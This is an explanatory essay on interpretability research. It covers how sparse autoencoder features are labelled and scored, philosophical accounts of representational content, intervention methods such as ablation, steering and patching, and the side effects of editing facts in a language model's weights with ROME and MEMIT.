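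Even in this dictionary, some latents drifted during the brief extra training towards directions that fewer of the other SAEs contained, so directions that other runs don't find can still help meet the training objective. All the runs also shared that objective, which rewards merging features that occur together. Agreement between seeds therefore shows what the activations and the training method determine jointly, and separating the two would require looking at what the network does with the latents.

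## Reading a feature's content from the inputs that activate it

Researchers can find the same latent in two dictionaries without knowing what it represents. They usually collect the texts that activate the latent most strongly, describe what those texts have in common, and treat that description as the latent's content. This method can assign content to thousands of latents with little effort, but a description that fits the texts can still be wrong about what the latent represents, and the latent may represent nothing.

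### Writing a label and scoring it

A researcher runs the network and its SAE over a large sample of text and records how strongly the latent responds to each token. A language model then reads some of the passages with the strongest responses and writes a label, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". A judge, usually another language model, uses the label to predict how the latent will respond to passages that the first model did not see when writing it. The label's score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

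*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* describes an early version of the procedure, which takes 64 tokens from each of 50,000 lines of web text. GPT-4 receives five of the twenty fragments that activate the latent most strongly and writes a label. GPT-3.5 then predicts the latent's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This method, called simulation, takes a lot of computation, so newer methods ask a judge model yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge uses the label to decide whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, the researcher marks some of the tokens, and the judge decides whether they fit the label. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, includes a detection-style score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better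 utility?* (2025) describes as the share of held-out passages that the judge classifies correctly.

Scores of 0.8 to 0.9 are common, and guessing gives 0.5. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.866 for neurons in a network where only a few can be active at a time, and 0.565 for those in an ordinary network. The test used 100 neurons, with ten passages that activated each neuron and ten that did not. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found an average of 0.838 in fuzzing tests of 500 random SAE latents from GPT-2 Small, stored on the website Neuronpedia.

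Chen also found that a judge could do better on those tests without reading the label. Neuronpedia cuts its activating passages to 17 tokens, usually with the strongest response on the ninth. The ninth token is nearly always marked in these passages and almost never in the others, so answering yes whenever it is marked scores 0.979. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the program's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, wherever they are, scores 0.969.

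This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut. Each judge saw only 16 cases in which the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, and the judges rarely followed it. Chen also tested simulation on passages cut from ordinary text at random places. With the right label, the guesses had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between latents. So labels carry information about when a latent is active, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 percent of the variance. A better simulator might predict activations more accurately from the same labels.

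### Strong and weak responses

Researchers usually label a feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly, which may not be typical. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gives an early example from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer looked like song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Someone with only the first dataset would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

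Strong responses can also differ from weak ones within a single dataset. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly when the test used only random fragments instead of a mixture of random and strongly activating ones, though the latents still scored better than the alternatives. This suggests that a label written from the top few examples often covers only part of a latent's activity. Sampling test passages in proportion to response strength, as in the *Sparse Transformer* test, makes this hard to notice, because a passage with a tenth of the response is a tenth as likely to appear.

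Templeton and colleagues directly checked weak activations of a few latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well activating texts matched each latent's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (clean match), and compared the ratings at different activation strengths. They chose latents with straightforward interpretations, so the results aren't representative. They also rated only texts that activate the latent, so the ratings can't be used to find texts that fit the label without activating it.

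### Texts that fit the label but leave the latent silent

One way to look for such texts is to have a language model write new ones that fit the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) calls a latent's tendency to activate on these texts its sensitivity, and lists eight latents with label scores above 0.9 but zero sensitivity. Three of these may be false alarms, because the generated passages began with the words that were supposed to activate the latent. The paper also reports latents with high sensitivity and label scores of 0.6 or less, which still tended to make sense to a human reader.

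Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found a systematic cause of such gaps. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". Another latent, 1085, is active on "short" and its variants.

The sparsity penalty explains this, as it does the combined latent for a blue square. Since "short" always starts with S, one latent that includes both the "short" and "starts with S" directions can represent the word exactly, at a lower penalty than two separate latents. The latent for "short" therefore also represents its first letter, and the broader "starts with S" latent does not activate on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

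They reproduced it with four planted features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with a broader one, the broader feature's latent stopped activating whenever the narrower feature was present.

Chanin and colleagues also checked that Gemma uses latent 1085 to represent that "short" starts with S. The latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that best predicts whether a token starts with S, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But its activation on "short" is about five times as large as latent 6510's activations, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction. Deleting latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than deleting any other latent did. After they removed the S component from latent 1085, deleting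 the rest had no significant effect.

Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Some of it may be avoidable, since Peng and colleagues followed a latent for words starting with "a" and found that it recovered its lost words in their largest dictionary.

A label can easily score well despite this problem. *SAEBench* illustrates absorption with a latent that is active on 95 percent of tokens starting with S. If one token in ten starts with S, the S tokens where it is inactive make up one token in 200. A test with ten tokens chosen at random from those where the latent is inactive would include one of these exceptions only about 5 percent of the time. The label "starts with S" would nearly always get a high score, although it is wrong about thousands of tokens in a large collection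 of text.

### Good labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They used fuzzing to score labels for 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, scores were similar for the random and trained networks, though the gap was wider in the smallest models.

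Even a random network usually gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector, and random layers can preserve much of the difference between tokens. An SAE can therefore find a latent that responds to a particular token. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random starting vector, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responds to the word "papers" and is accurately labeled. Some labels are much worse. In a copy with random weights, a latent responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but it is labeled as representing individuals or entities with authority over something.

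Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grows from layer to layer, and some latents respond to many different tokens and still fit their labels. In random networks most latents stay tied to one or a few tokens. A good label for a latent that responds to many different words is therefore better evidence of something the network learned than a good label for a latent that responds to only one, but an average score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of latent.

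A similar problem arises if the network is trained but the dictionary is partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of an SAE at or near random values and trained the rest. The latents of these SAEs had label scores of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, though these figures come from a single training run. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Up to 36 percent of the direction's squared length could still change, so those directions were not simply random. Still, the small difference in scores suggests that a latent can have a good label even if its direction was largely set before training. A label describes when a latent is active, but gives little evidence of whether the network uses its direction.

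### One latent or five

The label also depends on the dictionary. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in their 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary that is active on texts about mathematical transforms and data transformation, a sentence about Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, and the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which concerns the Transformers toys and films. It is also active on a question about CRGO cores, which are parts of electrical transformers.

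Peng and colleagues rewrote this latent's direction as a sum of directions from their dictionary of 131,072 latents, mainly those of separate latents for the word "transform", the idea of change, the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, and sequences of mathematical transformations. The question about autobots activates the franchise latent but not the other four. Describing the same vector, an analyst with the small dictionary would say that the model represents the question as having something to do with transforming, while an analyst with the large one would say that it represents the question as being about the franchise.

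However, many texts that activate the latent for change do not activate the small dictionary's latent, even though its direction includes part of the direction for change. So the small dictionary's latent is not equivalent to the larger dictionary's five latents joined by "or", and the content we would read from its direction differs from what we would read from the texts that activate it.

If the atomic theory is right, the small dictionary's latent is a mixture, and the large dictionary better describes what the model represents. But Peng and colleagues use the large dictionary's latents only as stand-ins for the true features. A still larger dictionary might split the franchise latent into toys and films, and the label would change again even though the model had not.

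### What a latent indicates

Philosophers have asked what it means to assign content to an internal state in this way, though mostly for brains. Indicator theories of content, the best known of which is Fred Dretske's, hold that a state means what it reliably indicates, as a tree's rings indicate its age. If the simplest version were right, automated labelling would be a nearly ideal way to find content, because the label would name the property that a latent's activity indicates and the score would measure how reliably the activity indicates it.

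Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem is the standard objection to this method. *The Concept of Representation in ML* gives the example of a brain state that dogs usually cause but that might also occur when someone sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the person has made a mistake. A theory of content has to allow for such mistakes, but if a state means whatever reliably causes it, this one may mean "dog or horse in poor light", and then no mistake has occurred.

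The "transform" latent has the same problem. It could be labeled "anything associated with the word 'transform'" or "mathematical transforms, or Kafka's story, or the toys, or electrical transformers." The first label gives the latent a single broad content and the second gives it a list of alternatives, but they pick out almost the same texts, so they would get almost the same score. Testing on more text can rule out a label that predicts badly, but it can't distinguish between two labels that make the same predictions.

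Scoring also never attributes an error to the network, because any mismatch between a latent's activity and its label counts against the label. For latent 6510, "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'" predicts activity better than "starts with S", so it scores higher, and the latent's inactivity on "short" doesn't count as an error. But the exception comes from the SAE and isn't an error by Gemma, which represents "short" as starting with S and uses that information.

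Fodor's solution was that horses cause the state only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if horses didn't. To test this in a network, an experimenter would have to break the link between dogs and the state, then check whether horses still caused it. A list of activating inputs doesn't contain that information.

Dretske and other philosophers responded by tying content to function. On this view, a state means what it has the function of indicating, which may differ from what causes it on a given occasion. Evolution can give a brain state its function, and training might do the same for a state in a neural network. In a random network, the latent for "papers" reliably indicates that word, but it doesn't have the function of doing so because the network was never trained. It therefore represents nothing on this view, although its label could score as well as one from a trained network.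 So a label's score doesn't show whether a state represents anything in this sense.

A high score supports the claim that, in texts like those in the sample, the latent tends to be active when the labelled property is present. It does not show that the network uses the latent's activity as a sign of that property. Templeton and colleagues test this second claim separately, by changing a latent's activation and observing what the model does. They also warn against reading too much into labels such as "deception", since a model can have a latent for lies simply because it knows about lying. A latent's effects can reveal content that its label misses. "The word 'short'" would be an accurate label for latent 1085, but only the deletion experiments showed that the rest of the network also uses the latent for the information that the word starts with S.

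## Reading a feature's content from its effects in the network

Deleting latent 1085 made Gemma worse at naming the first letter of "short". On one philosophical view, effects like this determine what a state means, and the inputs that activate it are only a clue. In Ruth Millikan's best-known example, a beaver slaps its tail on the water, which makes other beavers dive. The slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving helps beavers only when there is danger. The content depends on how the signal's consumers respond and when that response succeeds.

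This gives an answer to Fodor's case of the horse in poor light. If the state leads someone to whistle and throw a stick, and such responses have worked in the past because dogs were present, the state means "dog" and misrepresents the horse.

Millikan traced these successes to evolution, but language models did not evolve. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses the standard test case, Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. On a strictly evolutionary theory, Swampman's states mean nothing. Shea (2018) holds that they have no settled content at first but acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback and keeps some responses because they succeed. On Shea's account, training can give a network's states content in the same way.

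### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023) turned this kind of theory into a test for language models. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes her three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if:

- the pattern carries information about the property
- the system uses that information to perform the task
- the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

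Information is the easiest criterion to satisfy, because it requires only that knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. It is also symmetric. Smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke, so we can't tell from information alone which stands for the other.

It is harder to establish that a network uses the information a feature carries. Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto. Someone who mops up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not using the information it carries about streets. Similarly, an experimenter who deletes a latent and sees the model get worse may have shown only that the model uses the latent in some way. To show that the model uses the latent's information, the behaviour has to change in a way that fits the supposed content.

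Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion, by which Harding requires correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. A driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well if she stays on them, and a driver who holds an accurate map upside down can fail reliably. Yetman is right that accuracy and success don't always go together, but there is still a reason to keep the criterion. Without the possibility of error, nothing distinguishes the content "starts with S" from "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that Dretske's notion of carrying information can't supply this possibility, because on his definition a state carries the information that *p* only if *p* is true. The possibility of error has to come from something else, and the obvious candidate is how the network uses the state.

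### Three interventions

Suppose that $x$ is the activation vector, $d$ is a latent's direction (of length 1) and $f$ is the latent's strength on this input. Experimenters mostly do one of three things:

$$\text{ablation: } x - f d \qquad \text{steering: } x + s\,d \qquad \text{patching: } x + \big((x_{\text{other}} - x)\cdot d\big)\, d$$

Ablation removes the latent's contribution and tests whether a behaviour needs it. If nothing changes, another state may carry the same information.

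In steering, the experimenter adds the direction at a chosen strength $s$ to test whether strengthening it is enough to produce a behaviour. The strengths that work are often far above any the network reaches by itself, so steering may put the network in a state that no text would cause.

Patching runs the network on a second input, with activation vector $x_{\text{other}}$, and copies only its component along $d$, or within a subspace of several directions, into $x$. This tests whether the difference between the two activations along $d$ accounts for the difference between the two outputs. The network produced each copied value itself, although the combination with the rest of $x$ may be new.

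### A steering experiment

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied which latents are worth steering with. They sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 from the 2-billion-parameter model and 4,200 from the 9-billion-parameter model. They multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. This shortcut, called the logit lens, lists the tokens the latent would promote if the later layers left it unchanged.

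They then gave each latent an output score. They strongly amplified the latent while running the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability and rank of the best-placed token on the latent's list.

For the main test, they steered with each latent on 50 short prompts, let the model write up to 20 tokens, and counted how many came from the list. The texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens over all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 over those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. The test is partly circular because the same 20 words define both the output score and success.

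AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, is a better check because another language model judges whether the text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. On layer 20 of the larger model, the average score was 0.293 for all latents and 0.546 for those with an output score of at least 0.1, an improvement by a factor of 1.9. On layer 31 it rose from 0.387 to 0.470, a factor of 1.2. The "2–3x" improvement in the abstract is relative to the lower scores that the benchmark's makers had published for SAEs. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores of other methods. Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07 in both layers.

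*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the usual way of picking latents, by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour, does not select the best ones for producing it. It compared latents with a probe for the behaviour and found that those whose directions closely resemble the probe's tend to steer about equally well. Steering results therefore won't usually single out one latent as the vehicle.

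### Detecting a property and producing it

Arad and colleagues also gave each latent an input score. They took the texts that activate the latent most strongly, found the most activating token in each, and computed the share of those tokens that appear on the latent's list of 20. A latent scores high if it responds to the word "primary" and its list consists of forms of "primary".

Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. In roughly the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both. Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract features in the middle layers, so a test that compares words going in with words coming out may miss many of the latents that matter most.

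For example, a latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for "primary" but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school school school" and "primary school". A latent in layer 22, by contrast, had an output score of 0.81 for "hair" and an input score of zero. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

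Descriptions of a latent can also differ depending on whether they are based on its inputs or its effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels written from activating texts with labels written from a latent's effects on the output. The effect-based labels were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones. In some cases the two had to be combined to give the latent's meaning, and combinations of methods best predicted both what activates a latent and how it affects the output. Arad and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the quality of input-based explanations has a weak negative correlation, on average, with a latent's causal role.

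### What a latent means when the two readings conflict

Some of these conflicts disappear when we consider what effects the content should have. If a state means that the current word is "primary", a competent reader of English should expect "school" next, not "primary" again. The steered model wrote "school". Arad and colleagues describe it as continuing as though the previous word had been "primary", which is what one would predict from the input label. The output score was near zero because it measures only whether a latent makes the model produce the latent's own words.

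The few latents that scored high on both measures behaved similarly. One for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Latents with high input scores generally promoted words that tend to occur with their top word. Detecting a word is therefore different from producing it, but a latent that only detects a word can still have effects that fit its label.

The "hair" latent is a harder case. The words that activate it are not hair words, and its main effect is to make the model output "hair". It might mean that the next word is probably "hair". It might also be closer to an instruction to output "hair", which can be followed or ignored but not true or false. Neither reading makes it a belief about anyone's hair. Philosophers distinguish representations that are supposed to fit the world, such as a receipt, from those that the world is supposed to fit, such as a shopping list. Yetman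 limits his account to the first kind. There is little basis for telling the two apart near the output of a model that writes by predicting the next word.

When a feature's inputs and effects really do point to different contents, the effects should determine which is right. The effects that count are those at strengths the network reaches, and they must include changes in later layers as well as in the next word. Only the effects give a standard by which the state can be wrong. On this view, a latent that reliably indicates a property but has no effects has no content, however good its label. The inputs are still useful as evidence, since a state that never occurs in the right circumstances can't have acquired a function by guiding successful responses.

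Latent 1085 can be described as two vehicles that the SAE merged into one direction. The deletion experiments support this description, because only the S component mattered for spelling. One could instead say that the latent means "starts with S" for the processes that name first letters and "the word 'short'" for others. Harding's criteria allow this, because they apply relative to a task, but the first description is simpler. Yetman also objects to such relativity, since a map of Toronto explains trips between any two points in the city without becoming a new representation for each trip.

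### How patching can find the wrong vehicle

If effects can separate two vehicles that an SAE has merged, they might also select one decomposition of a whole layer. But an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes such a failure, and a tiny network of the kind the paper discusses is enough to show how it happens.

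The network receives a number $x$ and has three hidden neurons with the values $(x, x, 0)$. Its output is the first neuron plus twice the third, which is $x$. The second neuron doesn't affect the output and the third is always zero, so the vehicle for $x$ is clearly the first neuron.

Patching along the direction $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes only the second and third neurons. With $x = 1$ on the current input and $x = 5$ on the input that supplies the patch, the hidden state changes from $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 3, 2)$, and the output becomes $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$. An experimenter would expect this output if the direction were the vehicle for $x$. But the patch took information from the second neuron, which has no effect on the output, and moved it into the third. The third neuron does affect the output, but no input activates it without the patch.

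Other interventions expose the mistake. Patching only the second neuron or only the third does nothing. Setting both to zero leaves the output unchanged, whereas setting the first to zero destroys it. The patch also puts the network in a state it never otherwise enters, because the third neuron is always zero without it. The risk of this mistake is greatest when a program searches for the direction with the largest patching effect, since it will choose a combination like this one if it finds it.

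Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in language models. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that explanations most people would find reasonable also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. If they are right, the problem may be rare. But the arithmetic still shows that a successful patch alone doesn't identify a vehicle, and that ruling out the alternatives takes several kinds of intervention.

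### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction is the general framework behind patching. To show that a network implements an algorithm, the researcher gives a map from the layer's states to the algorithm's variables. Copying a variable's value from one input to another must then change the network's output as it would in the algorithm. The 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found passed a test of this kind. Most work on language models uses linear maps, which treat each variable as a direction or subspace.

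The definition does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if any invertible map is allowed.

The proof assumes that the layer's state is different for every input. The state then identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can assign to each state whatever value the algorithm would have computed. After an intervention, the map has to produce a state from which the later layers give the output the algorithm calls for. If the later layers can give every output from some state, the map can be built to produce the states it needs. The map then does all the computation. Sutter and colleagues found maps that perfectly matched a language model with random weights to an algorithm for deciding which of two named people a sentence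 should end with, a task the model couldn't do.

Researchers therefore have to restrict the maps, because the test excludes nothing if any map is allowed. But researchers who allow only linear maps assume that vehicles are directions or subspaces, which was supposed to be a finding. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

A use-based theory does suggest restricting the allowed readings to those that the network's own consumers perform. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a simple cut-off, so it can't use a variable that only an elaborate function can extract. But several layers together can compute elaborate functions, so the restriction loosens as more layers are counted as a single consumer. It would exclude the map for the random network, because that map performs computation that no part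 of the network performs. It would not pick out one list of vehicles, because consumers at different depths can read the same state differently. This result fits better with the position of Williams and colleagues, who cite causal abstraction as a framework in which high-level and low-level descriptions serve different explanatory goals, than with the hope of finding canonical units.

### Dictionaries trained on effects

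Another way to account for how the network uses a feature is to change the SAE's training objective. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary SAEs may learn more about the structure of the text than about the network's computation, because a direction can matter a lot for reconstruction but have little effect on the output.

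They trained three kinds of SAE on one layer of GPT-2 Small, each starting with 46,080 latents and using the usual sparsity penalty. The ordinary kind is trained to reproduce the layer's activations. An end-to-end SAE is instead trained to keep the model's next-token predictions the same when its reconstruction replaces those activations. The third kind has the same goal but must also reproduce the activations in all later layers. The table compares SAEs that preserve the model's performance about equally well. A latent counts as in use if it was active at least once in a sample of 500,000 tokens.

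| What the SAE has to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Final predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Final predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the SAE that matched later layers to explain the same amount of the model's behaviour. Counting vehicles by their effects would therefore give a smaller number than counting whatever helps to rebuild the layer. The ordinary SAE's latents were also more tightly clustered in direction, which suggests that some of its extra latents come from splitting features in ways that make no difference to the output. Automatic labels scored no worse for the SAE that matched later layers.

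But matching the output did not make the list of features unique. End-to-end SAEs learned quite different features when trained from different random seeds, while ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. Braun and colleagues conclude that many sets of features can give the same output distribution while sending the computation along different paths through the later layers. Similarly, two different hidden states in the small network above gave the output 5.

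When the SAE also had to match the later layers, different seeds again produced similar directions. This supports a weaker claim about use, namely that a vehicle's effects on every later layer constrain the list of vehicles far more than its effect on the network's output does. But matching the later layers is itself a form of reconstruction, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement comes from use. Some of this SAE's directions resembled the ordinary SAE's and others were very different, so each objective gave a stable list, but the two lists differed.

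### States that a model can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic selected states by what they dispose the model to say, instead of training a dictionary. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations affects the score of each token in the vocabulary, both immediately and later in the text. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives one direction per layer for each token. The direction for "spider" is the one that, on average, most directly makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

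These directions are the same every time for a given model and set of prompts, because the calculation involves no random seed, sparsity penalty or choice of dictionary size. Several variants of the calculation gave similar results.

The strongest evidence that the directions carry content comes from swaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. When the experimenters exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer changed to "6". The direction therefore does more than make the model likely to say "spider", because later layers use it to work out the number of legs. In 50 such prompts, with replacements picked at random from the same category, the swap produced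 the matching answer 70 percent of the time. Swapping the unstated animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is evidence that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain a bit of "8".

A single swap can also affect several consumers. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength raised that to 101. Swaps between countries succeeded most often and swaps between number words least often.

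The method doesn't need a fitted list, but it still requires decomposition. The vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so the decomposition isn't unique. To decide which token directions are present, Gurnee and colleagues look for a sparse combination of at most $k$ of them. They call the choice of $k$ "somewhat arbitrary" and mostly keep it at 25 or below, using 16 in one experiment and 25 in another. The list of directions also depends on the vocabulary instead of the random seed. A concept that takes two tokens to write has no direction of its own in the basic method, and a direction for a single word can't by itself represent a whole proposition.

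The part of the activation vector that these directions describe also never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance, but it has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for that step without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens could describe and a remainder. Swapping the describable part changed the answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the remainder, which held most of the variance. The figure for the remainder fell to 6 percent when the experimenters kept the lens directions for the concept at their original values.

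Other behaviour doesn't depend on these directions. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, its "Spanish" direction was active whatever the task. After this direction was swapped with "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that the text is Spanish must therefore be in at least two places, one that later layers use for reports and inferences and one that they use for writing. An experimenter who tested only the model's reports would have found one vehicle for this content and expected the swap to change the language the model wrote in.

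## Experiments that try to change one belief at a time

Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in a model's activations changes only how it handles the current text. Standing beliefs would be in the weights, so finding their vehicles requires changing the weights and observing the effects. If each belief has its own vehicle, the right tool could add or remove one belief without changing the others, just as Henry lost only his belief about the car keys.

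### Editing one entry in a table

The best-known tool is ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle", and it changes a single weight matrix $W$ in a single layer. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table. At the last token of the subject's name, the layer multiplies $W$ by an activation vector $k$, the key. The product $Wk$ is the value, which tells later layers something about the subject. To change the fact, ROME computes a value $v$ that leads to the new answer, then finds the new matrix that gives $v$ for this key while disturbing other keys' values as little as possible:

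$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys the layer usually receives. For the key $k_j$ of some other fact, the edited matrix gives

$$W'k_j = Wk_j + p\,(v - Wk), \qquad p = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

So $p$ is the share of the edit that carries over to the other fact. If $p$ is zero, the edit leaves the other fact unchanged, even though both facts use every number in $W$. Facts that share the same weights, like features that share an activation vector, can be separable as long as their keys barely overlap.

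### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the subject's tokens lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the undisturbed run back in, a few layers at a time, to find which layers restore the answer and therefore carry the information.

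Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing with ROME editing on 652 facts that GPT-J knew in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. ROME edits layer 6 by default, and its edits there achieved 99 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. Edits achieved over 96 percent in every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there.

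Tracing explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variance in editing success across four editing methods and five versions of the task. One version was erasing a fact, where location might be expected to matter more than it does for replacing one.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. If so, the original vehicle may survive the edit, and a successful edit doesn't show that the experimenter found that vehicle. Causal tracing may not locate the vehicle either, since the method tracks activations during one input and not the weights that store the fact.

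### What else changes

Changing one belief ought to change some others. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test from thousands of edits, each with questions about facts that should change and facts that should not. In their running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-2 XL answered correctly after edits with ROME, with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, and with MEND, which trains a network to make the edits.

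| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct logical consequence | Nicholas's siblings now include Prince | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| The new fact combined with one about the brother | The professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| The new fact combined with one about Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
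| A fact that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the last row means that the model lost about six in ten facts that the edit should not have changed. ROME's design probably explains much of this. Its key comes from the subject's name, so questions about Prince's mother and Prince's brother use similar keys, and $p$ is large. The entry that ROME changes is therefore closer to an entry for "Prince" than to an entry for any one proposition about him.

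In samples of 200 failed answers after ROME edits, between 20.5 and 27 percent repeated the original fact, depending on the model. The rest were evasions, wrong answers or unrelated text. Larger models handled the edits better. Cohen and colleagues got the best results without changing any weights, by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. So the models can draw many of the consequences of a new fact, although following a supposition isn't the same as having a belief.

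Later work disagrees about what the side effects are. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes them primarily to correlations between a model's internal representations, and holds that the other kinds of side effect derive from these correlations. The idea is still current, since *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Baser and colleagues on predicting ripple effects from how entangled the representations are.

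### Hundreds of edits

ROME and MEMIT severely damage a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) attribute this damage to the leakage term. After $n$ edits, the value for an unedited fact has shifted by the sum of $n$ terms of the form $p\,(v - Wk)$. A single leak with $p = 0.05$ is harmless. If the leaks point in random directions, their total grows with the square root of $n$ and is as large as one whole edit after 400 edits. If they all point in the same direction, the total reaches that size after only 20 edits.

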